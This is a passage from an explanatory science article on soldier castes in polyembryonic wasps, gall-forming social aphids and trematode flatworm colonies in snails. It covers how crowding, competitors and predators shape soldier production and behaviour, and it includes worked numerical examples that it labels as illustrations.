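The observed attacks, and the extra soldiers that appear after a competitor arrives, are evidence that soldiers defend their clone against rivals. Giron et al. add evidence from contests between American clones, in which female clones monopolized hosts while male clones coexisted. Since American male soldiers don't attack, this roughly compares clones with and without working soldiers, though the sexes may differ in other ways that affect the result. Lindsay reports that in experiments, the clone already in a host usually won because its soldiers could attack the newcomer while it was still an embryo. When two eggs entered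 a host at the same time, the clone whose soldiers emerged first had the advantage.

In Japan, aggression and success corresponded less closely. Researchers let one of three other parasitic species lay eggs in second-instar caterpillars that already contained a male or a female *Copidosoma* clone. *Copidosoma* emerged far more often than its competitors. Against *Glyptapanteles pallipes*, it emerged from 68 percent of hosts with male clones and 78 percent of hosts with female clones, while *G. pallipes* emerged from 20 and 12 percent, respectively. The results did not differ reliably between male and female clones for any of the three competitors.

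Male clones may contain enough soldiers to win even though each soldier attacks less readily. They may also be protected by the caterpillar's own immune defenses, which male and female clones enhance differently, according to Uka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2016) in *Sexual complementarity between host humoral toxicity and soldier caste*. The contests inside caterpillars therefore show that male clones compete well, but they don't show how much of that success is due to soldiers.

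The evidence for the second function comes from hosts that contain both a male and a female clone. The Japanese team sexed 1,000 adults from each of 92 such broods, collected in the field over four years. Males averaged only 3 to 6 percent of a brood, depending on the year. Lindsay notes that female soldiers attack their brothers much more often than their sisters. The soldiers recognize kin by cues in the membrane around each embryo. They continue to spare sisters even when food is very short, so the attacks don't seem to be a general response to crowding.

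It is less clear why sisters kill brothers. One hypothesis is that the sexes are in conflict over how many males survive. If males can also mate with females from other hosts, a male clone gains from having more survivors than its sisters need. *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (Dunn, Dunn and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea by presenting soldiers with siblings from crosses within one strain or between two strains. The hypothesis predicts more attacks on opposite-sex siblings from the between-strain crosses, which were less closely related, but soldiers were more aggressive toward closer relatives.

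Lindsay's observations of mating also weaken the conflict hypothesis. Brothers and sisters commonly mated after emerging from the same host, and males had few opportunities to mate after leaving it. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* also assumes that males have few such opportunities, and in its model both clones benefit from the killing.

Different soldiers in the same clone may perform the two functions. In the competition experiments that Lindsay describes, soldiers that emerged early attacked other *Copidosoma*, and later ones attacked other species. Defense is the better explanation for the Japanese male soldiers, since an all-male brood has no sex ratio to alter. However, more than half of broods in Japan contain both sexes, and in those a male soldier that attacked females would kill its brothers' future mates. The Japanese researchers had no data on whether male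 soldiers avoid attacking their sisters.

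## Aphid soldiers: crowding starts production and soldiers stop it

In the aphid *Tuberaphis styraci*, a nymph (an immature aphid) can still become either a soldier or a breeding adult after birth, whereas a *Copidosoma* embryo without germ cells can only become a soldier. Crowding makes a nymph more likely to become a soldier, and the presence of other soldiers makes it less likely.

### A gall colony and its soldiers

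*T. styraci* lives in Japan on the tree *Styrax obassia*. A founding female hatches from an egg that has survived the winter, then forms a small gall. The next year the gall grows into a coral-shaped structure at least 10 centimeters across, which can hold more than 20,000 aphids. In autumn, winged adults fly to other trees of the same species and bear males and females, which mate and lay the eggs that start new clones.

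A gall can contain more than one clone. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* mentions that some social aphids make risky journeys to other colonies. Relatedness in a gall can therefore fall below 1, and soldiers may defend aphids from another clone.

Aphid soldiers are always young, but species differ in how much reproduction their soldiers give up. In *Pemphigus bursarius*, nymphs attack intruders but have no special body form, according to *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*. In some other species, soldiers have a distinct body but can still grow up and breed. In *T. styraci* and many others, they have a distinct body and are sterile. A nymph that can still mature loses its future offspring only if it dies fighting, whereas a sterile soldier will have none even if it survives. When a sterile soldier dies, the clone therefore loses only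 the work it would still have done.

Few aphid species produce soldiers of any kind. *Patrolling and Cleaning* reports that about 80 of more than 5,100 aphid species are social. A clone benefits from soldiers only if they protect more reproduction than the clone loses by having them.

All *T. styraci* nymphs look the same at birth. At their first molt, some become soldiers, with a hard, greenish skin, and the others become ordinary second-stage nymphs, which are soft and yellowish. The ordinary nymphs go on to breed, while the soldiers stop growing.

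### Crowding matters more than colony size

The first evidence of what makes a nymph a soldier came from wild galls. The share of soldiers correlated more strongly with the density of aphids (0.86) than with their total number (0.59). But large colonies tend to be crowded, and crowded galls may also be older or have less food to spare, so a survey cannot establish the cause.

Researchers had to keep the aphids away from the tree to vary crowding directly. They stretched two layers of thin film over a petri dish 3.5 centimeters wide and put a sugary liquid diet between the layers, and the aphids sucked it through the film. Colonies lived on these dishes for more than two months and three generations, and their soldiers attacked and cleaned as they would in a gall.

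In *Density triggers soldier production in a social aphid*, Shibao, Kutsukake and Fukatsu (2004) found that a chamber with one adult produced few soldiers. In chambers with 10 to 20 adults, soldiers made up about half of the offspring after a month. Colony size could have explained this difference, so the researchers also varied density and colony size in separate experiments. They concluded that density was responsible. They believed this was the first experiment to identify an environmental factor that affects whether an aphid becomes a soldier.

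Density seems to matter in other aphids too. *Pemphigus* species that live more densely tend to invest more in defense. That comparison is about how species evolved, though, and doesn't show that individual nymphs in those species respond to crowding.

### When a nymph becomes a soldier

A *T. styraci* nymph can experience crowding both as an embryo inside its mother and between birth and its first molt. The researchers tested the two periods separately by changing the density at birth.

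| Before birth | After birth | Nymphs that became soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Uncrowded | About 10% |
| Uncrowded | Crowded | About 10% |
| Crowded | Crowded | About 40% |

If the two effects simply added up, crowding both before and after birth would have produced about 20 percent soldiers. Crowding before birth seems to make a nymph more responsive to crowding afterward, but it doesn't commit the nymph to becoming a soldier, since about nine in ten nymphs crowded only before birth developed normally. The team concluded that whether a nymph becomes a soldier is finally determined after birth, probably late in the first stage.

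Because this decision comes late, a nymph can still become a soldier if its gall becomes crowded after it is born. In another social aphid, *Colophina arma*, sterile soldiers are already distinct at birth. Embryos shorter than 0.6 millimeters all look alike, but late in development the bodies of soldier and normal embryos differ measurably. A *Colophina* clone that needs more soldiers must therefore wait for new ones to be born.

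### The cue is contact with live non-soldiers

Crowded aphids encounter more neighbors, waste and chemicals. Shibao, Kutsukake and Fukatsu tested which of these leads to soldiers (*The proximate cue of density-dependent soldier production in a social aphid*, 2004). They kept breeding adults with live normal nymphs, live soldiers, dead normal nymphs, shed skins, droplets of honeydew (the aphids' sugary waste) or wax. Only live normal nymphs effectively induced soldier production.

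The researchers then compared chambers with and without a partition that kept the aphids from touching. Soldiers appeared only where the aphids could touch, which ruled out a scent in the air or a substance spreading through the liquid diet as the cue. The researchers suggest that the cue combines physical contact with skin chemicals that differ between soldiers and other aphids. Skin chemicals alone are unlikely to be the cue, because freshly dead nymphs should still carry them.

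This cue is more specific than density. Contact with soldiers would not induce more soldiers, even in a gall packed with a thousand of them. The researchers put the companions with breeding adults, so the result applies most directly to mothers. Nymphs also respond to crowding after birth, but may not use exactly the same cues.

### How soldiers limit their own number

The share of soldiers rises with density but then levels off, both in wild galls and on the artificial diet. This may be because soldiers suppress the production of more soldiers. Shibao, Kutsukake and Fukatsu (2004) found evidence of this in *Density-dependent induction and suppression of soldier differentiation in an aphid social system*. They compared the effects of 30 normal nymphs, 60 normal nymphs, and 30 normal nymphs together with 30 soldiers.

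Sixty normal nymphs induced a higher proportion of soldiers than 30 did, and the mixed group induced a lower proportion than either. Soldiers therefore seem to counteract the effect of the normal nymphs around them. If they had no effect, the mixed group should have matched the group of 30 normal nymphs, and if they acted only as additional neighbors, it should have come closer to the group of 60.

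Suppression may not be the only reason the share levels off. Perhaps only some nymphs can become soldiers, however crowded they are. The researchers left both explanations open. They put the plateau at around 50 percent, although *Temporal division of labor in an aphid social system* (Shibao, Kutsukake and Fukatsu, 2021) reports that the share in mature galls often exceeds 60 percent. The share of soldiers living in a gall can differ from the share of nymphs becoming soldiers because it also depends on how long each kind of aphid stays there.

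### A worked example of the feedback

A small simulation shows how induction and suppression could keep the share of soldiers steady. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented except for the soldiers' average lifespan of about three weeks. Suppose that part of a gall always contains 60 non-soldiers, and that 40 nymphs reach their first molt each week. The percentage of them that become soldiers is

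4/3 × (number of non-soldiers) − 1/2 × (number of soldiers)

A third of the existing soldiers die each week. With 60 soldiers, the formula gives each nymph an 80 − 30, or 50, percent chance of becoming a soldier. Twenty nymphs therefore become soldiers, replacing the 20 that die. Now suppose a predator kills all 60 soldiers and then leaves. The last column shows what would happen if the chance of becoming a soldier stayed at 50 percent.

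| Time | Soldiers | Share of soldiers | Chance that a nymph becomes a soldier | Soldiers if the chance stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 60 | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| Just after | 0 | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| 1 week later | 32 | 35% | 64% | 20 |
| 2 weeks later | 47 | 44% | 57% | 33 |
| 3 weeks later | 54 | 47% | 53% | 42 |
| 4 weeks later | 57 | 49% | 51% | 48 |

After a colony loses soldiers, their number recovers whether or not soldiers suppress the production of new ones, because new soldiers keep appearing while few are left to die. If they do suppress it, the colony has almost as many soldiers after two weeks as it would otherwise have after four. A return to the usual share would therefore not prove suppression. Researchers would have to show that an unusually large fraction of nymphs became soldiers after the loss.

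Suppression also keeps the share of soldiers from rising too far. If soldiers had no effect on the nymphs, a nymph's chance of becoming a soldier would stay at 80 percent and the colony would settle at 96 soldiers, or 62 percent. With suppression, but half as many non-soldiers and half as many nymphs molting each week, it would settle at about 18 soldiers, or 38 percent. A real colony would probably respond more slowly than this one, because crowding before birth also affects nymphs.

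The feedback resembles the one in a raider ant colony, where foraging reduces the larval hunger that sends ants out. But a raider ant can stop foraging when the larvae are fed, while an aphid colony with too many soldiers loses the excess only as soldiers die.

The researchers suggest that this system suits the way a colony in a gall develops. A young colony is small and uncrowded, so nearly all its nymphs grow up to breed. If each adult bore 20 daughters, three generations without soldiers would yield 8,000 potential breeders. If half the daughters in every generation became soldiers, there would be only 1,000. Later, when food and space are scarcer and the colony attracts more predators, giving up some growth does less harm. This account is plausible, but the researchers call it hypothetical. They did not measure whether colonies with the usual share of soldiers did better than colonies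 with more or fewer.

### Young soldiers clean and old soldiers attack

*T. styraci* soldiers also divide labor among themselves, mainly by age. In the 2021 study, Shibao and colleagues gave soldiers on an artificial diet some colony waste and watched them for an hour, counting a soldier as cleaning if it pushed a piece of waste for at least five seconds. Then they touched the soldiers with a fine brush and counted an attack if a soldier climbed onto the brush and tried to sting within ten seconds.

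Researchers tested 124 soldiers ten days after the molt and 101 soldiers twenty days after it. The younger soldiers cleaned, and some of them also attacked. The older ones did not clean, and only some of them attacked. This difference could have arisen without any soldier changing its behavior, for example if the cleaners died sooner. The researchers therefore tested another 52 soldiers at both ages, and these soldiers' behavior changed in the same way.

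The researchers also tapped wild galls and collected the soldiers that came out, then broke the galls open and collected those still inside. Newly molted soldiers lived for another 21 days on average, other soldiers from inside the gall for 10, and those that had come out for 5. The soldiers that came out also attacked more, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had selected them by their response to a disturbance. The laboratory groups don't have this problem because the researchers sorted them by age alone.

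Soldiers of different ages also tended to be in different parts of the gall. Newly molted soldiers made up 42 percent of the soldiers in pieces from the upper part of the gall but 4 percent in pieces from around the openings at the bottom. Old soldiers made up 24 percent in the upper pieces and 54 percent in those around the openings, where predators are most likely to enter. Shibao and colleagues suggest that soldiers gradually move down as they push waste toward the openings, helped by gravity.

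This arrangement reduces the work a colony loses when soldiers die defending it. The colony loses 5 days of work if a predator kills a soldier with 5 days left to live, but about 21 days if the soldier has just molted.

Cleaning is important because thousands of aphids in a closed space produce a lot of honeydew, shed skins and corpses. Soldiers push these out through the openings. *Linoleic acid as corpse recognition signal in a social aphid* reports that soldiers recognize corpses at least partly by a fatty acid.

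In some species, the plant makes cleaning unnecessary. *Plant Manipulation by Gall-Forming Social Aphids for Waste Management* compares two closely related aphids on the same kind of tree. *Ceratovacuna japonica* soldiers clean their open galls, which have a water-repellent lining, while *C. nekoashi* soldiers live in closed galls and don't clean. When researchers put dyed water into a closed gall, the spongy inner surface absorbed it all. The jobs soldiers do therefore depend partly on the gall.

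### Fighting predators

The brush test shows whether a soldier will attack but not whether the attack protects the colony. In the wild, *T. styraci* soldiers cling to hoverfly and lacewing larvae, sting them with their mouthparts and inject toxic saliva. This can paralyze or kill the predator, which usually falls off the gall with the soldiers still attached.

Soldiers of *Pseudoregma bambucicola*, an aphid that lives on bamboo, have long horns and hind legs. According to *Functional Morphology and Defensive Behavior in a Social Aphid*, *Pseudoregma* soldiers can crush hoverfly eggs with their horns. A single soldier can also lift a newly hatched hoverfly larva and may drop from the colony with it. Losing one sterile soldier harms the colony less than letting the larva stay and eat the soldier's relatives.

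Hattori, Ono and Itino (2022), in *Positive geographic correlation between soldiers’ weapon size and defensive prowess*, tested whether soldiers are better armed where predators are more common. They compared two populations of *Ceratovacuna japonica*, whose soldiers have horns and enlarged forelegs and face the predatory larvae of a butterfly and a moth. Larger weapon size was associated with better defense, which supports the idea that the weapons are useful. But two populations can differ in many ways besides their predators, so this is weak evidence that predators caused the difference in weapons.

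### Plugging a gall with body fluid

The clearest evidence that soldiers protect a colony comes from another task, gall repair, in *Nipponaphis monzeni*, an aphid that forms galls on the tree *Distylium racemosum*. Moth larvae can break through the thin, soft walls of young galls, according to AIST (2020), the Japanese institute whose researchers studied the repairs. When this happens, soldiers gather at the hole, release large amounts of whitish fluid from their rear ends and stir it with their legs until it hardens.

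The repair usually kills the soldiers, as Science News' *How aphids sacrifice themselves to fix their homes with fatty goo* reports. Some soldiers get stuck in the fluid and become part of the plug. Dozens of soldiers may work on one hole. The fluid closes the hole within an hour, according to Yong (2009) in *The suicide plasterers*.

Kutsukake, Shibao and colleagues (2009), in *Scab formation and wound healing of plant tissue by soldier aphid*, tracked damaged galls. Discover magazine reports that after a month, 18 of 22 repaired galls (82 percent) still had healthy colonies, but only 1 of 12 unrepaired galls (8 percent) had survived.

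This comparison alone could be misleading, because some of the unrepaired galls had failed to complete a repair naturally and their colonies may already have been weak. Yong describes how the researchers addressed this by interfering with some repairs and making others by hand. The gall always died when they soaked up the soldiers' fluid with tissue, but most galls survived when they closed the hole with glue. Survival therefore depended on the hole being closed, whether or not soldiers had closed it.

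In the second stage of repair, the plant grows new tissue across the hole within a month, while many of the surviving soldiers stay around it. When the researchers killed the aphids in repaired galls with insecticide, the plant did not close the wound, even though the plug was still there. Regrowth therefore needs living aphids. Soldiers are the most likely cause because of their position around the hole, but the experiment can't confirm this because the insecticide killed every aphid in the gall.

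Hamilton's rule easily explains such a sacrifice. If a colony's chance of surviving the month rises from 8 to 82 percent, the deaths of even 100 soldiers are a small loss in a gall that holds thousands of their clone-mates. Repair brings less benefit in summer, when the colony will soon leave the gall anyway. Soldiers no longer repair holes then, and damaged galls soon die. Yong says that *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, which usually lives in smaller colonies, repairs its galls without using body fluid but takes much longer.

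### What differs inside a soldier

The body of an *N. monzeni* soldier is full of large blood cells that contain fat droplets and the enzyme phenoloxidase. The fluid around these cells contains large amounts of the amino acid tyrosine and an unusual protein made of repeated units. Insects normally use phenoloxidase to form scabs over their own wounds, and many of the genes involved are especially active in the soldiers' large cells. The soldiers therefore seem to repair the gall with an enlarged version of this wound-healing system.

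*T. styraci* soldiers have different equipment. They produce a protein-digesting enzyme in the gut and inject it into predators as venom.

It is unclear how contact with other aphids turns a nymph into a soldier. Abbot, Tooker and Lawson (2018), in *Chemical Ecology and Sociality in Aphids*, describe the molecular mechanisms behind aphid soldiers as poorly understood. Juvenile hormone is an obvious candidate because it helps regulate caste in ants, bees and termites, and a hormone could also carry the effect of crowding from a mother to her embryos. Crowding also makes many aphids bear winged young, so soldier development may use some of the same mechanisms as wing development.

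Researchers can use the artificial diet to look for the switch by raising genetically identical nymphs in crowded and uncrowded dishes and comparing their gene activity late in the first stage, before their bodies differ. Even in the most effective treatment, only about 40 percent of the nymphs became soldiers, so a crowded sample would contain both future soldiers and future breeders. Testing the nymphs one at a time would help separate them, especially if the ones that attack a brush are already becoming soldiers, as Shibao and colleagues suspect.

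## Flatworm colonies in snails: a soldier caste and the threat it answers

A trematode colony lives in a snail much as social aphids live in a gall. In some trematode species, small rediae with large mouthparts defend the colony. Some biologists regard these rediae as a permanent caste, like the sterile soldiers of the aphid *Tuberaphis styraci*, while others think they are young animals that fight now and may breed later.

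### How one larva takes over a snail

The best-studied colonies live in the California horn snail, a salt-marsh species. The adult worms live in birds, where they reproduce sexually, and their eggs leave in the birds' droppings. According to *Mortality affects adaptive allocation to growth and reproduction*, a larva called a miracidium either swims to a snail and infects it, or hatches after a snail eats the egg. Inside the snail, this one larva produces a colony of genetically identical worms.

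The clone can contain two asexual stages, the sporocyst and the redia. A sporocyst is little more than a sac of reproductive tissue and embryos. A redia also has a gut, a mouth and a muscular pharynx, or throat, which it uses to suck in food. Swimming larvae called cercariae leave the snail. In the horn snail's parasites, they form cysts in or on fish and invertebrates, and the cycle begins again when a bird eats one of these hosts.

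The infection castrates the snail but does not seem to shorten its life, which can last at least six to ten years. A colony that keeps its snail can therefore release cercariae for years. In *Himasthla* sp. B, which has no formal name yet, a mature colony makes up about 24 percent of the weight of the snail's soft tissue, according to the species account *Himasthla, Dietz, 1909*. Infected snails grow about twice as fast as uninfected ones.

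At least 18 trematode species castrate California horn snails, so a colony may well lose its snail to another species. When two species infect the same snail, one generally kills the other, according to *Sociality in Parasitic Flatworms*. Species with rediae tend to beat species that have only sporocysts, because sporocysts have no mouths and can't bite.

Competition isn't always fatal. In New Zealand, *Philophthalmus* often shares a mud-flat snail with *Maritrema*, which has only sporocysts. *Evolution, phylogenetic distribution and functional ecology of division of labour in trematodes* (Poulin, Kamiya and Lagrue, 2019) reports that sharing roughly halves the number of cercariae a *Philophthalmus* colony produces in the long term.

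### The soldiers of *Himasthla*

In 2011, Hechinger, Wood and Kuris described the first trematode soldiers, in *Himasthla* sp. B. They found two sizes of redia, with few in between. Yong's *Attack of the cloned soldier worms* reports that the large ones were plump and sluggish, while the small ones were slim and about five times as fast. Nearly all the large rediae contained embryos, but none of the small ones did.

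The large rediae tended to be in the snail's gonad, while the small ones were common in the mantle, the tissue near the shell opening, where new parasites are likely to enter.

The researchers then put rediae together with other trematodes. The small rediae attacked worms of other species and worms from other colonies of their own species, but not their clone-mates. They swallowed small opponents whole and tore open the sides of large ones to suck out the contents. Large rediae could attack too but rarely did.

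Researchers have since found a similar pattern in other marine species. *Freshwater trematodes differ from marine trematodes* (2024) compiles the earlier measurements, and the next table shows some of them. The fourth column is approximate because it is calculated from the second and third.

| Species | Body volume, large redia ÷ small redia | Pharynx volume relative to body, small ÷ large | Actual pharynx volume, small ÷ large | Attack rate on other species, large and small |
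|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Himasthla* sp. B | 63 | 20 | 0.3 | 0%, 100% |
| *Himasthla rhigedana* | 21 | 21 | 1.0 | 0.4%, 81% |
| *Cloacitrema michiganensis* | 141 | 40 | 0.3 | 0%, 31% |
| *Parorchis acanthus* | 216 | 114 | 0.5 | 0%, 12% |
| *Euhaplorchis californiensis* | 28 | 31 | 1.1 | 0%, 7.9% |

Attack rates can't be compared between species, because some studies counted attacks per redia and others per trial. Within each species, though, small rediae made nearly all the attacks. A small *Himasthla* sp. B redia has a very large pharynx for its body size, but it is only about a third as large as a reproductive's.

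### Soldiers or juveniles?

Galaktionov and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the small rediae are simply young. They studied *Himasthla elongata*, which lives in periwinkles, and argued that ordinary growth could explain how small and large rediae differ. If the pharynx grows less than the rest of the body, a young redia will have a relatively large pharynx. A young redia may also move more and have no embryos yet.

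Much of the evidence for soldiers fits this explanation as well. The 2024 study examined freshwater trematodes with no good sign of a soldier caste, and in 47 of 61 infections the small rediae still had larger pharynges for their size, so a relatively large pharynx is a poor way to identify a soldier. Poulin and colleagues point out that small rediae may be common near the shell opening because they drift there. The lack of embryos can also mislead, because in ten of the 14 marine species listed in the 2024 study, at least one team had used the lack of reproductive tissue to classify rediae as small.

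The shortage of medium-sized rediae is better evidence, since a colony of growing animals ought to contain every size. Hechinger and his co-authors added that few worms die inside the snail, so few reproductives need replacing. This low turnover suggests that most soldiers never breed, but it doesn't show that they are unable to, and it would make medium-sized rediae rare even if soldiers could grow into reproductives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony has 1,000 reproductives, that 5 percent of them need replacing each year, and that a soldier takes a month to grow into a replacement. Fifty soldiers a year would grow up, but only about four would be medium-sized at any time, and researchers could easily miss them.

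To test whether soldiers can become reproductives, researchers could compare a soldier with a young reproductive of the same size, to rule out the effect of growth. They could also remove the reproductives and see whether any soldiers replace them.

### *Haplorchis pumilio*

Metz and Hechinger (2024) made the first comparison in *The physical soldier caste of an invasive, human-infecting flatworm is morphologically extreme*. *Haplorchis pumilio*, the flatworm they studied, can infect people and has spread around the world with its host, the freshwater snail *Melanoides tuberculata*. The flatworm's colonies contain mature reproductives, immature reproductives and soldiers, which the researchers could readily tell apart.

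The soldiers have no germinal mass, the tissue that produces embryos. Immature reproductives of similar size already have reproductive organs, so small size alone doesn't explain why soldiers lack them. Soldiers also have a pharynx five times as large as that of either immature or mature reproductives. Slow growth of the pharynx can't explain this absolute difference, because a soldier would have to lose most of its pharynx to become a reproductive. Metz and Hechinger also found that soldiers follow a different developmental path from reproductives.

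Soldiers also behaved differently from reproductives. In laboratory trials, soldiers readily attacked other trematode species that infect the same snail, whereas neither mature nor immature reproductives showed any aggression. The immature reproductives' lack of aggression suggests that soldiers are not just young reproductives. The soldiers kill with strong bursts of suction, according to UC San Diego's *Human infecting parasite produces sterile soldiers like ants and termites*. Metz and Hechinger calculated that in southern California, *H. pumilio* causes about 94 percent of the deaths from competition among the trematodes in its host snail.

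Unlike the soldiers of *Himasthla* sp. B, those of *H. pumilio* did not attack members of their own species from other colonies. The soldiers may be unable to recognize these flatworms as strangers, or such fights may do both sides too much harm to be worthwhile.

Like soldiers of the wasp *Copidosoma*, *H. pumilio* soldiers lack the cells needed to reproduce. Removing the germ-line cell in the wasp showed that its loss comes before soldier development, but nobody has done an equivalent experiment with a trematode. The missing germinal mass could be what turns a young worm into a soldier, or it could result from some earlier event. Jorge, Dheilly and colleagues (2022), in *Association between parasite microbiomes and caste development and colony structure*, say that the mechanisms that produce castes are poorly understood, especially in clonal animals.

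### The other species

The evidence for *Philophthalmus* is less complete, but it includes the second kind of test. Poulin's group learned to keep rediae alive outside the snail and raised soldiers without any reproductives. After 50 days the soldiers had grown only a little and were still about a tenth the size of reproductives. Few showed signs of developing a germinal mass. Poulin and colleagues conclude that soldiers appear unable to replace reproductives, but the result is unpublished, and the few exceptions leave open whether some soldiers could.

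Rediae can also fail to grow in culture for other reasons. In the 2024 freshwater study, small rediae born in culture stayed the same size for ten weeks, even though the survey found no clear soldier caste in freshwater species. The *Philophthalmus* result is more convincing because its culture did allow some growth. Over 28 days, soldiers with competitors to eat grew 37 percent larger than soldiers without them.

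*Philophthalmus* reproductives are more flexible. When researchers put fewer soldiers in a dish with *Maritrema*, the reproductives spent more time in contact with the competitor. Reproductives that spent more time on defense produced fewer cercariae. A colony that loses its soldiers can therefore put up some defense while it replaces them, but it probably can't turn soldiers into breeders.

For the species in California horn snails, the evidence for a permanent caste is mainly body form, behavior and the scarcity of forms between soldiers and reproductives. Garcia-Vedrenne, Quintana and colleagues (2016), in *Social Organization in Parasitic Flatworms*, concluded that four of these species have permanent soldiers. Metz and Hechinger are more cautious and write that the soldiers in all earlier reports may be able to turn into reproductives. Their caution is somewhat more credible because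 Hechinger was also an author of the 2011 and 2016 papers.

The growth explanation is most plausible for *Himasthla elongata*, the species that Galaktionov and colleagues studied. Its small rediae attacked other species in 40 percent of observations and its large ones in 14 percent, a much smaller difference than in *Himasthla* sp. B. Studies also disagree about whether its small rediae lack reproductive tissue. The species may divide labor by age, with young rediae fighting and older ones breeding. Permanent sterility is well established for *Haplorchis pumilio*, likely for *Philophthalmus*, and unproven for the rest.

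### More soldiers where invasion is likelier

Some colonies have more soldiers than others. Resetarits, Torchin and Hechinger (2020), in *Social trematode parasites increase standing army size*, asked whether colonies have more soldiers where invasion is more likely. They dissected 5,520 horn snails from California and Panama and used the proportion infected at each site as a measure of threat, because a colony is likely to encounter more trematode larvae where more snails are infected.

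They then counted the soldiers and reproductives in 168 colonies of six species, from 26 sites in ten estuaries. Each colony was the only one in its snail. Bigger colonies and bigger snails contain more soldiers anyway, so they controlled for the number of reproductives and snail size.

Colonies under the greatest threat had about twice as many soldiers as those under the least (an estimated 1.97 times as many, 95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 3.06). In the model, the expected number of soldiers is multiplied by *e*^(0.68*p*), where *p* is the proportion of snails infected. A site with 50 percent of its snails infected would have about 19 percent more soldiers per colony than a site with 25 percent. The pattern was similar in five of the six species. The sixth, *Himasthla rhigedana*, seemed to differ, but not clearly enough to justify a separate slope.

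Colonies under greater threat did not keep a larger share of their soldiers near the shell opening, although the researchers had also expected this. Resetarits and colleagues suggest that soldiers may move there only during an invasion, which the researchers could not have seen in snails with a single colony.

### Local adaptation or adjustment?

Soldier numbers could come to match the local threat in two obvious ways. Under local adaptation, trematodes in a dangerous area have evolved to make more soldiers, and a colony makes that many whether or not anything attacks it. Under adjustment, any colony can make more soldiers when it detects a threat.

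The two explanations predict different geographic patterns because birds carry trematode eggs between sites. A population can adapt locally only if it stays separate long enough for selection to change it. The sites in this study covered only about 100 square meters each, and a bird that feeds at one can easily drop eggs at the next. Flatworms at neighboring sites should therefore be genetically similar, and if genes alone set the number of soldiers, their colonies should have similar numbers of soldiers too. The figures below are invented.

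| Site | Snails infected | Soldiers per 1,000 reproductives, local adaptation by estuary | Soldiers per 1,000 reproductives, adjustment by each colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estuary A, site 1 | 20% | 400 | 300 |
| Estuary A, site 2 | 60% | 400 | 500 |
| Estuary B, site 1 | 40% | 500 | 400 |
| Estuary B, site 2 | 80% | 500 | 600 |

Both explanations predict more soldiers on average in estuary B, so comparing the estuaries can't distinguish between them. Comparing sites within each estuary can, because only adjustment predicts more soldiers at the more dangerous site.

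In the real data, the threat at a colony's own site predicted its soldiers better than the average threat across the estuary or latitude did. On AICc, a score that balances closeness of fit against complexity, the site model beat the estuary model by 2.8 points, or odds of about 4 to 1, and the latitude model by 4.5 points, or about 9 to 1. This favors adjustment, but not overwhelmingly. *Parasitic worms have armies, and produce more soldiers when needed* (2020), a release about the study from the University of California San Diego, leaves the choice between the two explanations to future work.

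Survival could produce the same pattern without either process. If colonies differ in how many soldiers they make, those with few are more likely to lose their snails at a dangerous site, so snails collected there will mostly hold colonies with many. Moving infected snails between sites and counting soldiers some months later would be a better test. Locally adapted colonies would keep the numbers typical of their old site, while colonies that adjust would shift toward those of the new one. Researchers would also have to record which colonies died, to separate adjustment from survival.

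### What happened when *Philophthalmus* met a competitor

Early field data showed no sign that *Philophthalmus* colonies adjust their proportion of soldiers to competition. Kamiya and Poulin (2013) report that Leung and Poulin found between 0.76 and 3.27 soldiers per reproductive in a single population in 2011, so soldiers made up 43 to 77 percent of a colony. The ratio did not differ between colonies that shared their snail with another species and colonies that had a snail to themselves.

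Later experiments did find relatively more soldiers in colonies that shared a snail with *Maritrema*. Researchers kept naturally infected snails in the laboratory for a year, and by the end these colonies had many more soldiers per reproductive than the others. This does not prove that *Maritrema* caused the difference, since the snails had been infected before the study began. Lagrue et al. (2018) therefore exposed snails that already contained *Philophthalmus* to *Maritrema* eggs. Here too, colonies had relatively more soldiers in the snails that became infected with *Maritrema* than in those that did not.

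Survivorship is a less likely explanation. If soldiers keep *Maritrema* out, it should have been most successful at invading colonies that had few soldiers to begin with. The invaded colonies should therefore have had fewer soldiers, but they had more. *Maritrema* colonies were also smaller where *Philophthalmus* had more soldiers, which suggests that the soldiers were effective.

The experiments and the 2011 survey may both be right. A colony needs weeks or months to change its ratio because it has to produce new rediae, and a survey of wild snails can't show whether a competitor arrived last week or last year. A colony that is alone may also have recently killed an invader and still have the extra soldiers. Ratios also vary more than fourfold for other reasons, so such a survey could easily miss a real effect.

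On a larger scale, however, field data show that *Philophthalmus* colonies generally have a smaller proportion of soldiers in places where *Maritrema* and other competitors are rare than in places where they are common. Gulls carry the worms between these places and keep the populations genetically similar, so Poulin and colleagues think the difference is more likely to come from colonies adjusting their proportion of soldiers than from local adaptation.

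The trigger for this adjustment is unclear. Resetarits and colleagues interpret the *Philophthalmus* experiments to mean that colonies add soldiers only while a competitor is in the snail. But the colonies they studied in horn snails had more soldiers at dangerous sites even with no detectable competitor. They suggest that a colony may keep extra soldiers after a failed invasion, but nobody has tracked a colony through such an invasion.

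*Philophthalmus* colonies raise their proportion of soldiers in response to some kinds of trouble but not others. Starving the snail for ten weeks had no significant effect on the proportion, and neither did strongly acidified seawater. A second *Philophthalmus* clone in the same snail made colonies smaller but did not change their proportion of soldiers. Drilling a hole in the snail's shell raised the proportion within 12 weeks, by about as much as a competitor does. *Save your host, save yourself* reports that about 5 percent of these snails in the wild carry repaired shell damage from predators. Poulin and colleagues suspect that the soldiers fight microbes that enter through the hole, but they have not shown that soldiers can do this, and the colony may be reacting to the snail's stress instead.

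To test whether extra soldiers help a colony, the same group set up small colonies in dishes, each with a fixed number of reproductives. Colonies with more soldiers produced more cercariae when *Maritrema* was present. Without *Maritrema*, extra soldiers neither clearly helped nor obviously harmed the colonies. The researchers had supplied the soldiers, however, so the experiment tested whether keeping soldiers harms a colony, but not whether producing them does.

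### Marine and freshwater species

Until 2024, soldiers were known only in trematodes that live in marine or estuarine snails. Poulin and colleagues counted 15 species in three families, including one known only from unpublished data. They tentatively infer that soldiers evolved three times, because the families are not one another's closest relatives.

A soldier caste should be more useful in a long-lived snail, where a colony has more future reproduction to protect. Freshwater snails tend to have shorter lives than marine snails, so the 2024 comparison tested whether trematodes in freshwater snails lack soldiers. The researchers collected 3,496 snails in Vermont in the summer of 2019, added a few later, and got usable measurements from 61 infections by about 20 species.

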